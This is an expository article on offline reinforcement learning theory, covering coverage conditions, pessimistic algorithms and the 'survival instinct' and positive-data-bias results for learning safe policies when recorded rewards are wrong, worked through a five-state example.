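# Learning good and safe policies from recorded data when the reward may be wrong: what the data must satisfy

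## The problem: a fixed record of behaviour and an unreliable reward

Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying anything new while it learns. In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Errors are harmless in a video game, but they can hurt patients in a hospital or passengers on a road. Hospitals and carmakers often have long logs of what people and machines did before, and offline learning uses those logs instead of new trials.

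Most of the theory assumes the rewards in the log are correct, but in practice somebody has to choose them. The rewards in a log of taxi journeys may reflect only speed when the company also cares about safety, and a hospital log may have no rewards until an analyst adds them. A learner trained on the wrong rewards may still behave well by the right ones. Whether it does depends heavily on which situations and actions the log contains.

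### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r that gives a number r(s, a), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces an episode.

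The return J_r(π) is the total reward that a policy collects on average, and there are two conventions for the total. With a finite horizon, every episode lasts H steps and the return is the plain sum. With discounting, episodes have no fixed end, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value for some γ between 0 and 1:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 behaves roughly like a horizon of 100 steps. The regret of a policy is the return of the best policy minus its own return, with both returns measured under the same stated reward.

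A policy's occupancy measure d^π(s, a) is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s. With a finite horizon, this is an average over the H steps; with a discount factor γ, earlier steps get more weight. The return is the sum of d^π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, multiplied by H in the finite-horizon case or by 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted case. A policy's return therefore depends on the reward function only at the pairs the policy visits.

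An offline dataset is a collection of transitions (s, a, reward, s′). The data distribution μ(s, a) is the frequency of each state-action pair in it, and the support is the set of pairs with positive frequency. Theorists usually treat the transitions as independent draws from μ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) does this for simplicity. Real logs come from one or more behaviour policies, such as the habits of doctors or drivers.

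### One hundred episodes, recorded in two ways

A problem with five states is enough to follow most of the argument. Every episode starts at S and lasts three steps. S has two actions, "left", which leads to the good ground G1 and then G2, and "right", which leads to the bad ground B1 and then B2. Every other state has only one action. Each step earns 1, except those taken at B1 and B2, which earn 0. Going left therefore returns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and going right returns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

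Someone runs 100 episodes, and 30 go left while 70 go right. The wide dataset keeps every episode in full. The narrow dataset stops recording a right-going episode after its first step, as a safety supervisor might switch off a robot heading towards a ledge. This example is based on a grid world in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), where the recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava.

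| Recorded step | Narrow: count (share) | Wide: count (share) |
|---|---|---|
| S, left | 30 (18.75%) | 30 (10%) |
| G1 | 30 (18.75%) | 30 (10%) |
| G2 | 30 (18.75%) | 30 (10%) |
| S, right | 70 (43.75%) | 70 (23.3%) |
| B1 | 0 | 70 (23.3%) |
| B2 | 0 | 70 (23.3%) |
| All steps | 160 | 300 |

The narrow dataset still includes B1 as the place where a right turn ends, but has no record of what happens from there.

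The simplest method for either dataset is behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. At S, both datasets show 30 left turns and 70 right turns, so the cloned policy goes left 30% of the time and returns 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 on both, with a regret of 1.4. Because cloning does not use the reward, wrong reward labels cannot make this result worse, so 1.6 is a useful baseline for other methods.

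### Coverage

To do better than the clone, a learner has to judge policies that differ from the one behind the data. The usual measure of how well a dataset supports such a judgement is the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

By convention, 0/0 is 0 and a positive number divided by 0 is infinity. Pairs the policy never visits therefore do not matter, but a single visited pair that is missing from the data makes the coefficient infinite. C(π) cannot fall below 1, because the occupancy and the data distribution each sum to 1. If it is near 1 for the best policy, the data look much like an expert's own record, and plain imitation may be enough (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

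A dataset has single-policy coverage, also called single-policy concentrability, if C(π) is finite for one chosen policy, normally the best one. All-policy coverage requires one finite bound on C(π) that holds for every candidate policy.

The policy "left" spends a third of its time at each of S-left, G1 and G2. Its coefficient is (1/3) / (30/160) = 1.78 on the narrow dataset and (1/3) / (30/300) = 3.33 on the wide one. The policy "right" has a coefficient of (1/3) / (70/300) = 1.43 on the wide dataset. On the narrow dataset its coefficient is infinite, even though the right turn at S is the most common step there, because the policy goes on to B1 and B2, which do not appear in that dataset. So the narrow dataset covers only "left", while the wide dataset covers every policy with a ratio of at most 3.33.

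All-policy coverage is easy in a problem with one real choice but quickly becomes infeasible as choices multiply. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each action opens a new branch. With A actions per step and H steps, the tree has A^H paths, and no data distribution can bring the worst coverage coefficient below A^H. For two actions and twenty steps, this bound is already more than a million.

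### Pessimism

Pessimism means scoring a policy by a low estimate of its value wherever the data are thin or missing. Chen and colleagues show the need for it with a choice between two options whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, where each observation carries random noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain the good option N − 1 times and the bad one once. A learner that picks the highest observed average will sometimes choose the bad option because its single observation happened to be high, and its expected loss is at least 0.075 however large N is. The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty of √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) from each average, where n is the number of observations of that option, A the number of options and δ the tolerated chance of failure. With two options and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.2 after one observation and about 0.03 after ten thousand, so the rule is very unlikely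 to choose the bad option. The rule works because it chooses the option with the highest lower estimate, and (with high probability) no lower estimate exceeds the true value. The loss is then at most the amount by which the rule underestimates the best option, however much it underestimates the others.

That is how pessimism replaces all-policy coverage by single-policy coverage. For the choice among A options, the theorem that Chen and colleagues present bounds the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

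4 √( C log(4A/δ) / N ),

where C is the coefficient of the best option, once N is at least 8C log(2/δ). In a full decision process with finitely many states the bound keeps its shape: up to constants and logarithms it is the square root of (number of states × C) / ((1 − γ)³ N). The learner never has to know C. This is just as well, since C depends on where a policy goes, and hence on dynamics that nobody has written down. Jiang and Xie prove a counterpart for large state spaces in which the comparison policy can be any policy that the data cover. If the data miss the best policy, the learner can still compete with the best of those they include.

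Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that if the coefficient is infinite for the policy one hopes to match, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Pessimism is one way to work with partial coverage, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead uses a weaker, Bayesian notion of coverage that accounts for a posterior distribution over possible models.

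These bounds depend on the ratio C/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. In the five-state problem, the ratio for "left" is 1.78/160 on the narrow dataset and 3.33/300 on the wide one. Both equal 1/90, where 90 is the number of recorded steps on the left-hand path. Apart from logarithmic terms, the two datasets therefore give the same guarantee for learning to go left, and the 140 extra steps on bad ground neither help nor hurt. That seems about right when the labels are correct.

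### What coverage cannot buy, even with a correct reward

The bound for finite problems grows with the number of states. A learner working from camera images or free text will almost never see the same state twice, so it has to generalise. It does so using a function class, which is a set of candidate value functions that each predict the return from a given state and action. The hope is that the amount of data needed will depend on coverage and the size of the class, not the number of states.

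Two assumptions about the class are common. Realizability means that the class contains the correct value function. Bellman completeness means that using any candidate in the class to predict the value of the next state, then adding the immediate reward, gives a function that is also in the class. In supervised learning, the counterpart of realizability is enough when the data span the relevant features, but here it is not. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes a 2022 theorem of Foster and colleagues in which the class contains the value function of every policy and the all-policy coefficient is at most 16, yet the data requirement grows with the cube root of the number of states. Che attributes this to spurious data, meaning recorded situations that no policy could reach, such as a cleaning robot that somebody placed on a shelf. The learner has no way to identify these situations as irrelevant,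 and they spoil its estimates.

One solution is to require complete episodes from a real behaviour policy, which makes it possible again to learn from a reasonable amount of data under those same assumptions. The wide dataset meets this condition, but the narrow one does not because its episodes are cut off. This difference does not matter in a problem with five states.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) settled an open question by proving that realizability of the best policy's value function, Bellman completeness and single-policy coverage are not jointly enough for offline learning. The construction starts with a choice between two actions whose average rewards are 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ, with Δ small. Each action leads into its own large set of intermediate states, and each set leads to a different final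 state. The data contain only one action, z, at both final states. If the first action was the slightly better one, z earns 1 and is the best choice. If it was the other, z earns 0, and the best choice is one of two unrecorded actions, one of which earns 1 and the other −2.

Both crowds would have a value of exactly 1 for an agent that knew everything, so the correct value function does not distinguish them. But an agent with only the data can safely obtain that value from only one of them. To find the safe crowd, it must either detect the difference Δ in the first reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or recognise an intermediate state that appears in both a record of the first step and a record of the second, which takes on the order of √|S| samples, where |S| is the number of states. The full theorem shows that an error of ε requires at least a constant times (1/ε) · min(√|S|,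 1/Δ²) samples, even though the coverage coefficient of the best policy stays constant and the function class has only four members. Complete episodes do not remove the difficulty in long problems.

Usually, a learner that can't tell apart two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only about Δ, but in this construction it loses about a half. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a second kind of difficulty, in which a learner can know the value function almost exactly and still be unable to decide which policy is safe to run.

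An earlier and smaller example has the same cause. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe a state with two equally valuable actions. Both are in the data, but one leads to a state whose own actions are not. Without a penalty for straying from the data, an algorithm may take that action even with unlimited data, and then has no data to guide its next choice. With such a penalty, Zhan and colleagues obtained a guarantee that requires only single-policy coverage from the data, provided that the learner's classes contain both the right value function and the right ratio between occupancy and data (each defined for the penalised problem). Liu and colleagues list other conditions that keep the decision manageable, including a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. Jiang and Xie's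 guarantee avoids the impossibility result differently, by requiring the class to contain the value function of every candidate policy, not only the best one.

Finite coverage is thus necessary in the worst case but not sufficient for large problems. The recurring danger is a recorded action that leads to a state with no recorded actions, as the right turn does in the narrow dataset.

### When the labels are wrong

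Every guarantee so far assumes that the recorded reward is correct. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner has the exact reward function, and Li and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing offline theory gave performance guarantees only when the reward in the data is the true one. Without that assumption, we must distinguish the true reward r from the data reward r̃. People judge the policy by r, which the learner may never see, while r̃ is the number recorded with each transition. In the setting of Li and colleagues, r lies between 0 and 1, r̃ lies between −1 and 1, and r̃ comes from a set of candidate rewards called the reward class R̃. The class is misspecified if it does not contain r. Only the recorded rewards may be wrong, since the states, actions and transitions in the record are still correct.

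Suppose a learner trains on r̃. The ordinary theorem still holds, with r̃ in place of r throughout: for any policy that the data cover, the learned policy π̂ does nearly as well under r̃. Let π⋆ be the best policy under the true reward, and suppose the data cover it. Its advantage over π̂ under the true reward splits into three parts:

J_r(π⋆) − J_r(π̂) = [J_r(π⋆) − J_r̃(π⋆)] + [J_r̃(π⋆) − J_r̃(π̂)] + [J_r̃(π̂) − J_r(π̂)].

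The theorem bounds only the middle bracket, and that bound shrinks with more data. The outer brackets measure how much the labels understate the best policy's value and overstate the learned policy's value. The theorem bounds neither of these, and adding data with the same labels does not change the understatement.

Suppose the data reward in the five-state problem is r̃ = 1 − r, so that steps at B1 and B2 are labelled 1 and all others 0. Under these labels, "left" returns 0 and "right" returns 2. On the wide dataset, a learner that fully meets its guarantee goes right and has zero regret under the data reward. Under the true reward its regret is 2, the largest possible in this problem, and the three brackets equal 3, −2 and 1. Its true return is 1, below the 1.6 of the clone that ignored the labels.

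In the narrow dataset, the same false reward labels all 160 recorded steps 0, because the steps it would have labelled 1 were not recorded. The ordinary guarantee is now nearly useless, because it only ensures a return under r̃ close to that of "left", which is 0, and both policies satisfy that. The learner's choice at S depends on the value it assigns to the missing steps, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner assigns them a low value and goes left. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay close to the recorded data the survival instinct, and they call a dataset positively biased when following the tendency also leads to good behaviour under the true reward.

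So two datasets that are equally good for learning to go left under the ordinary theory can lead to completely different results when the labels are false, with the dataset that contains less giving the better result. Which datasets make the choice of candidate reward harmless?

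## Pessimism as a hidden rule to stay within the data

When a learner can collect new data, the usual advice is to overrate the actions it has rarely tried, so that it tries them and learns their value. Steier explains that this fails offline because no new data arrive to correct inflated estimates, so the learner ends up choosing actions that the data barely support. Pessimism instead lowers the estimates for rarely tried actions. Jiang and Xie describe this as keeping the learner inside the current data distribution, whereas optimism pushes it out.

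Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves almost as if it were explicitly constrained to stay within the data while maximising the recorded rewards. This constraint arises from the gaps in the data without anyone programming it, and it is what the survival instinct means formally.

### The constrained problem

Li and colleagues attach a cost to every state-action pair:

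c_μ(s, a) = 0 if μ(s, a) > 0, and 1 if μ(s, a) = 0.

Adding up this cost over an episode, in the same way as a reward, gives J_c(π), the average number of steps that policy π spends outside the support. (With a discount factor, later steps count for less.) On the narrow dataset of the five-state problem, "left" has a cost of 0 and "right" has a cost of 2, one for each step at B1 and B2. The constrained problem is to

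maximise J_r̃(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ 0.

Costs are never negative, so only a policy that never leaves the support satisfies the constraint. Let π† be the best such policy under the data reward. Such a policy exists whenever the data cover π⋆, because π⋆ then stays within the support. Research on safe reinforcement learning often uses problems of this form, called constrained Markov decision processes, but a designer usually writes the cost function there, whereas the dataset determines it here.

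The constraint applies to whole episodes. Turning right at S costs nothing at that moment, and the cost arrives one step later, at B1.

With finite data, a learner can only solve the problem approximately. A policy is a δ-approximate solution if its return under the data reward is at most δ below that of π† and its cost is at most δ. Such a policy can break the rule slightly, and by doing so it may earn a higher return than π†. The sensitivity function κ(δ) is the largest amount by which the return of any δ-approximate solution can exceed that of π† under the data reward.

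Under the earlier false labels r̃ = 1 − r, a policy that goes right with probability p has a cost of 2p and gains 2p in data reward, so κ(δ) = δ for δ up to 2. Small violations bring only small gains, so a moderate penalty is enough to prevent them. If κ(δ) stayed large as δ shrank to zero, no fixed penalty would be enough.

### How large a penalty the narrow dataset needs

Suppose a learner adds up the recorded labels along each path and, if the path leaves the data, applies a single penalty P and stops counting.

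| Labels on the recorded steps | Score of "left" | Score of "right" | Learner goes left if |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0 | −P | P > 0 |
| True reward negated | −3 | −1 − P | P > 2 |
| Worst case within [−1, 1] | −3 | 1 − P | P > 4 |

In the worst case, every step on the left-hand path has the label −1 and the right turn has the label 1. Once P exceeds 4, no labels between −1 and 1, even correct ones, can change the choice at S, so the learner no longer uses the reward to make that choice. In a summary for a wider audience, Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline RL*) attribute offline learners' behaviour to both return maximisation and the survival instinct, and add that the survival instinct sometimes overrides return maximisation.

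Behaviour cloning also prefers recorded actions, but it has no such tendency to stay within the data. On the narrow dataset, all of its right turns lead outside the recorded data. Imitating one step at a time keeps an agent within the data only under stronger conditions, for example if all the recorded episodes are complete.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the difference in their five-by-five grid world. Reaching a key earns 1, touching lava earns −1, and any other move earns −0.01. They recorded 100 episodes that take the best route to the key and 400 that run into the same patch of lava and end there. An agent that reaches the key stays there, so the successful episodes last the full 20 steps. The clone took the most common recorded action in each state, walked into the lava and got a return of −1.19.

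They compared it with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which works backwards from the last step. PEVI estimates the value of a recorded action by a formula that Steier gives as

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a).

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, P̂V̂ is the estimated value of the next state, and Γ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. In the grid world, Γ was a constant divided by the square root of the number of records. An action with no record at that time step received a fixed floor value below the lowest return possible under the labels. PEVI achieved a return of 0.92, the best possible, with true, zero, random and negated labels. The grid world's transitions are deterministic, so Γ was unnecessary, and the floor value alone made the route into the lava unattractive.

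### Admissibility

A general theorem needs a definition of pessimism that does not depend on how an algorithm produces it. Li and colleagues use the following one. Fix a data reward r̃ and consider every reward r̄ that equals r̃ on the support and takes any values between −R and 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is R-admissible if, with high probability, its learned policy π̂ satisfies

J_r̄(π) − J_r̄(π̂) ≤ e(π)

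for every policy π and all of these rewards at once. The error e(π) must shrink to zero as the dataset grows, provided that the coverage coefficient C(π) is finite. The property must hold for every data reward in the reward class.

The condition covers infinitely many rewards, but all of them produce the same dataset, so the learner receives the same input whichever one is real. An ordinary offline guarantee that allows rewards as low as −R therefore applies to each of them. Li and colleagues point out that the proofs need no extra statistical allowance for the size of the set of rewards, because all estimation is on the support, where the rewards agree.

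This comparison makes the learner cautious. Its error has to vanish only relative to policies that the data cover, so it can miss high rewards where there is no data, but it can't incur large losses there. Suppose all 160 labels in the narrow dataset are zero and the reward at B1 and B2 is some unknown x. The policy "left" returns 0, and a policy that goes right with probability p returns 2px. An R-admissible learner must come within e of the return of "left" even when x = −R, which requires p ≤ e/(2R).

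### Why an admissible learner stays within the data

In their proof, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the data reward r̃ for every step outside the support, which gives the penalised reward r̃ − λc_μ. The term c_μ is zero on the support, so the penalised reward agrees with every label in the dataset.

A suitable price comes from a relaxed problem in which the cost may be as high as δ. Let π_δ be its best policy. By the duality theory of constrained problems, there is a price λ_δ at which π_δ also maximises

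J_r̃(π) − λ_δ (J_c(π) − δ)

over all policies, with J_r̃(π_δ) as the maximum. The policy π† has no cost, so it scores J_r̃(π†) + λ_δδ on this measure, which cannot exceed J_r̃(π_δ). But π_δ gains at most κ(δ) over π† in data reward. It follows that λ_δ ≤ κ(δ)/δ.

The next step raises the price by 1, giving the reward r† = r̃ − (λ_δ + 1)c_μ. Outside the support, r̃ is at least −1, so r† is at least −(κ(δ)/δ + 2). An algorithm that is R-admissible for R = κ(δ)/δ + 2 must therefore have low regret under r†. Li and colleagues state the requirement as R = K/δ + 2, where K is an upper bound on κ. They also assume that the data cover π†, which is automatic when there are finitely many states and actions. Together these conditions give

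J_r†(π†) − J_r†(π̂) ≤ e(π†).

This inequality limits the data reward that the learned policy gives up. The policy π† pays no charge, while π̂ pays either nothing or something, so removing the charges can only narrow the gap between them:

J_r̃(π†) − J_r̃(π̂) ≤ e(π†).

It also limits the time spent outside the support. At the lower price λ_δ, no policy can beat π† by more than κ(δ). Raising the price by 1 takes a further J_c(π̂) from the learned policy and nothing from π†. The learned policy must then trail π† by at least J_c(π̂) − κ(δ), but admissibility allows it to trail by at most e(π†). Hence

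J_c(π̂) ≤ κ(δ) + e(π†).

Li and colleagues give the slightly looser bound δ + κ(δ) + e(π†). Either bound shows that the learner approximately solves the constrained problem, and their main theorem about wrong rewards builds on this result.

With the labels r̃ = 1 − r on the narrow dataset, λ_δ is 1. The raised penalty is 2, which lowers the reward at B1 and B2 from 1 to −1. "Right" returns −2 and "left" returns 0 under the penalised reward, so a learner with an error of 0.1 goes right at most 5% of the time.

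The amount of pessimism needed depends on κ. Li and colleagues show that κ(δ) ≤ Lδ if some finite penalty weight L already enforces the original constraint. Then R = L + 2 is enough for every δ, and only the statistical error remains. Without such a weight, R may have to grow without limit as δ shrinks.

### Three ways to make a learner pessimistic

Li and colleagues argue that nine existing algorithms are admissible if their settings are pessimistic enough. Some estimate the values of actions directly, while others first learn a model of how the environment responds.

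| | Adversarial critic or model | Penalty for rare pairs | Removal of rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates values directly | ATAC, PSPI | VI-LCB | PPI, PQI |
| Learns a model first | ARMOR, CPPO | MOPO | MOReL |

Most of the value-based algorithms share a setting, V_max, that limits all value estimates to the range from −V_max to V_max. A reward of −R at every step adds up to −R/(1 − γ), so V_max must be at least R/(1 − γ) for the algorithm to be R-admissible.

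*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2022) introduced ATAC, which trains a policy (the actor) against a value estimator (the critic). The critic is the value function f that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the recorded pairs, which measures how much better the actor's choices look than the recorded actions. The second is the mismatch between f and the recorded labels and transitions, weighted by a constant β. The actor is the policy that does best in this unfavourable comparison. Cheng et al. proved that the resulting policy outperforms the one that collected the data for a wide range of β, and that with the right β it competes with the best policy the data cover.

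PSPI is similar, but its critic minimises the actor's estimated value at the start of the episode without comparing the actor with the recorded actions. On the narrow dataset, no record limits the value of B1, so the PSPI critic sets it to −V_max, and the actor goes left if V_max is large enough. The ATAC critic compares the actor with recorded behaviour that goes right 70% of the time. If the actor goes right less often than that, the critic can make it look worse by giving B1 a high value. Under the formal objective, the actor's best reply is to go right exactly 70% of the time, as the clone does.

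The admissibility proof for ATAC does not cover this case, because Li and colleagues assume that the data distribution is a mixture of the occupancy measures of whole policies. Recordings that are cut short break this assumption. ATAC still did well on such recordings in their experiments, but the proof does not explain why. The proof for PSPI does not need the assumption.

VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) uses penalties in the same way as PEVI, but for problems with a discount factor. It starts with every value at −V_max, splits the data into batches and updates its estimates with one batch at a time. The penalty for a pair with m records in the batch is 2V_max √(L/m), where L is now a statistical constant. For five states and two actions at 95% confidence, L in the proof is above 13,000, so the penalty does not fall below V_max until a batch holds more than 50,000 records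 of the pair. These constants suit a proof about very large datasets but would make the algorithm useless on 160 steps.

The error bound for VI-LCB is the earlier bound for finite problems multiplied by V_max, with the number of actions as an extra factor inside the square root. The bound therefore grows in proportion to V_max, and so to the pessimism R one wants to guarantee, which means that extreme pessimism strengthens the deterrent but weakens the statistical guarantee. Doubling R requires four times as much data to keep the same bound.

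PQI, or pessimistic Q iteration, estimates how frequent each pair is in the data, multiplies the value of any pair below a threshold b by zero, and chooses the action with the highest resulting value. The original algorithm assumed that values are never negative, which makes zero the worst possible score. Li and colleagues extend the range down to −V_max but leave the multiplication by zero in their pseudocode. As written, the pseudocode removes the pessimism when labels are negative. Under negated labels on the narrow dataset, B1 would have a value of 0, "right" would score −1 and "left" would score −3. An implementation would have to give rare pairs a value of −V_max to match the claim.

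MOReL handles this more directly. It fits models to the data and treats a pair as unknown if models that fit about equally well disagree about it. Every unknown pair then leads to an artificial state where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −X at each step. Choosing X ≥ R makes the algorithm R-admissible, and the penalty works whatever the sign of the labels.

The proofs apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, and often to adjusted versions of the algorithms. For example, MOReL and MOPO originally assumed a known reward function, but Li and colleagues analyse variants that learn it. They only outline the argument for MOPO, and they give no admissibility proof for IQL or CQL, which are popular with practitioners.

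### Actions that leave the data only occasionally

For problems with a finite horizon H, Li and colleagues claim that κ always shrinks at a known rate:

κ(δ) ≤ (2H + 1)δ.

The argument is that labels lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can gain more than 2H in data reward by leaving the support. A penalty of 2H + 1 per step outside would deter every departure, as long as each policy that leaves spends at least one step outside on average. The proof treats this condition as a fact. It holds when each action either certainly leads out of the data or certainly does not, but it can fail when the environment is random.

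A counterexample that is not in their paper changes the five-state problem so that turning right leads to G1 with probability 0.99 and to B1 with probability 0.01. The data still contain nothing at B1 or B2, so a right turn leaves the data only once in a hundred episodes. The left turn is labelled −1, the right turn 1 and everything else 0. With a single penalty P for leaving the data, the left turn scores −1 and the right turn scores 1 − 0.01P. The learner therefore goes left only if P is above 200, compared with 4 for the worst labels in the original problem.

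The bound on κ fails too. An episode that slips spends two steps outside the support, so "right" has a cost of 0.02, and it gains 2 in data reward. So κ(0.02) = 2, but the formula with H = 3 gives a bound of only 7 × 0.02 = 0.14.

The repair uses q, the smallest positive cost of any policy that makes no random choices. In a finite problem, q is above zero and κ(δ) ≤ 2Hδ/q, so κ still goes to zero and the theorem keeps its general form. But the pessimism it requires now depends on the rarest way of leaving the data, and the dataset may contain no example of it. If each right turn has a 1% chance of slipping, the chance that a dataset with 70 right turns contains no slip is 0.99^70, or about 49%.

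### The value floor in the experiments

Li and colleagues tested ATAC and PSPI on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets that includes simulated walking and hopping robots. With γ = 0.99, their value floor was −200 if no label was below −1, which is twice the lowest return that such labels can produce. If any label was below −1, the floor was lower. Since V_max must be at least R/(1 − γ), a V_max of 200 gives R = 2.

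The theorem requires R = K/δ + 2, which is more than 2 whenever leaving the data can increase the data reward. By definition, κ is at most 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 here. If nothing better is known about K, and δ is 1 (1% of discounted time outside the support), the theorem requires R = 202 and a floor of −20,200.

A floor of −200 rules out any action that is certain to leave the data at the next step, if the agent has an alternative that stays inside. Such an action scores at most 1 − 0.99 × 200 = −197, while staying inside scores at least −100 under any labels between −1 and 1. Actions that leave the data only occasionally are harder to rule out. Suppose one action has the label −1 and always stays within the data, and another has the label 1 and leaves with probability 0.01 each time. Repeating the safe action forever scores −100. Repeating the risky one scores about −49, so the learner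 chooses it and leaves the data after 100 steps on average. Preventing this would take a floor below about −302, which is much closer to the floor that Li and colleagues used than to the −20,200 that the general bound requires.

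## Positive data bias: the definition and the main theorem

A sufficiently pessimistic learner's performance depends on which policies the data allow it to choose. It can only choose "left" on the narrow dataset, but it can choose either turn on the wide one, where the reward labels determine which it picks. Li and colleagues introduced positive data bias to measure how much wrong labels can still harm the performance of a learner that chooses only among the policies the data allow.

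### The definition

A data distribution μ is 1/ε-positively biased with respect to a reward class R̃ if, for every δ ≥ 0,

max over r̃ in R̃, max over π in Π†(r̃, δ), of [ J_r(π⋆) − J_r(π) ] ≤ ε + O(δ).

Here Π†(r̃, δ) is the set of δ-approximate solutions to the constrained problem. For any candidate reward, every policy that nearly maximises it while hardly ever leaving the data must have true regret of at most ε plus a term proportional to δ.

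A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and ε = 0 counts as infinite positive bias. Every dataset meets the definition for some ε, because the true regret cannot exceed H (or 1/(1 − γ) with discounting). It is therefore more useful to ask how large ε is than whether a dataset has the property.

Because ε is a maximum over candidate rewards, a single bad candidate is enough to make it large, however unlikely that candidate is. ε is also a maximum over policies, so when several policies tie under the labels, the worst of them determines its value. For example, if every label in the wide dataset is zero, all policies tie, "right" is among the solutions, and ε is 2. It remains 2 even though a particular algorithm may break the tie in favour of "left".

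Because the bound must hold for every δ, the candidate rewards have to prefer good policies by some minimum margin. Suppose the data reward is a scaled-down copy of the true one, r̃ = αr with α between 0 and 1. On the wide dataset, a policy that goes right with probability p has regret 2αp under the data reward and 2p under the true reward, so a δ-approximate solution can have a true regret of δ/α. For α = 0.1 that is 10δ, which the O(δ) term absorbs, so ε = 0. But if the class contains αr for every α above 0 and up to 1, no single constant works. For any δ, some α is small enough that always going right has regret below δ under αr, so ε is 2 even though every candidate ranks the policies correctly.

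The value of ε depends on the reward class and the true reward as well as the data, although the name "positive data bias" suggests a property of the data alone. Suppose the people who judge the agent want it on the ground called bad, so that the true reward is 1 − r. The narrow dataset is unchanged, but "left" now has a regret of 2, so ε = 2. Even with correct labels, a pessimistic learner still goes left, because the data lack the steps that would earn the reward. Li and colleagues warn about this case, and add that relabelling a dataset with a different reward cannot easily remove a social bias, such as a racial or gender bias.

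### The main theorem

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every candidate reward takes values between −1 and 1.
- At least one policy never leaves the support.
- For every candidate reward, the data cover the constrained solution π†, meaning that C(π†) is finite.
- For every candidate reward, the sensitivity κ(δ) is at most some finite K and tends to 0 as δ does.
- The data distribution is 1/ε-positively biased with respect to R̃.
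- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to be (K/δ + 2)-admissible for a chosen δ > 0.

Then for every data reward in the class, with high probability,

J_r(π⋆) − J_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι), where ι = δ + κ(δ) + o(1),

and o(1) stands for a statistical error that vanishes as the dataset grows. (A companion bound limits how often the policy leaves the data, which is what makes the theorem relevant to safety.)

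The proof relies on the survival instinct, which under these assumptions makes the learned policy an ι-approximate solution to the constrained problem for whichever r̃ produced the labels. The definition of positive data bias holds for every δ, so setting δ = ι gives the bound.

The assumptions on coverage and on κ matter mainly in infinite problems. For example, the assumption on κ fails in a state with one safe action labelled −1 and infinitely many others labelled 1, where action number n leaves the data with probability 1/n. For every δ > 0, some action gains 2 over the safe one while leaving the data with probability below δ. So κ(δ) never drops below 2, and no finite penalty makes all of these actions worse than the safe one.

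The theorem does not require the data to cover the best policy π⋆. If the data miss π⋆, the theorem still applies, but with a larger ε to account for the loss.

More data can reduce ι, sometimes slowly, but not ε. Halving ι requires halving δ, which roughly doubles the required pessimism K/δ + 2. For VI-LCB, keeping the same statistical error then takes four times as much data, and halving the statistical error as well takes about 16 times as much. The increase is much smaller where a fixed penalty is enough.

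### When the labels could be anything

Suppose the reward labels may be arbitrarily wrong, so that R̃ contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1. The condition then requires every policy that stays within the data's support to be near-optimal under the true reward.

To see why, suppose we take any deterministic policy that stays inside and label every action it takes 1 and every other action −1. Under these labels, it has a higher return than any policy that behaves differently. Every deterministic policy that stays inside is therefore optimal for some labels, so the definition limits its true regret to ε. The same limit applies to randomized policies that stay inside, because their return is a weighted average of the returns of deterministic policies that also stay inside.

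On the narrow dataset, a policy that goes right with probability p has a cost and a true regret of 2p each. A δ-approximate solution has a cost of at most δ, so its regret is at most δ whatever the labels are, and ε = 0. On the wide dataset, every policy has zero cost. If the labels are negated, always going right is the best policy according to them, but its true regret is 2, so ε = 2.

| Reward class | ε, narrow dataset | ε, wide dataset |
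|---|---|---|
| Only the true reward r | 0 | 0 |
| All copies αr with 0 < α ≤ 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the zero reward | 0 | 2 |
| The true reward r and 1 − r | 0 | 2 |
| Every reward in [−1, 1] | 0 | 2 |

For the labels 1 − r on the narrow dataset, κ(δ) = δ. If δ = 0.05 and the statistical error is 0.1, then ι = 0.2, so the true regret is at most 0.2. On the wide dataset, the theorem's bound on regret exceeds 2, which is uninformative because every policy there has regret at most 2.

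### Why more coverage can hurt

Widening the support adds policies that stay inside it and never removes any. If the labels are correct, ε is the regret of the best policy that stays inside the support, so widening it can only lower ε. If the labels could be anything, ε is the regret of the worst such policy, so widening the support can only raise ε. For one particular wrong reward, widening the support can raise or lower ε, since the new data may contain a policy that is better under both the wrong reward and the true one.

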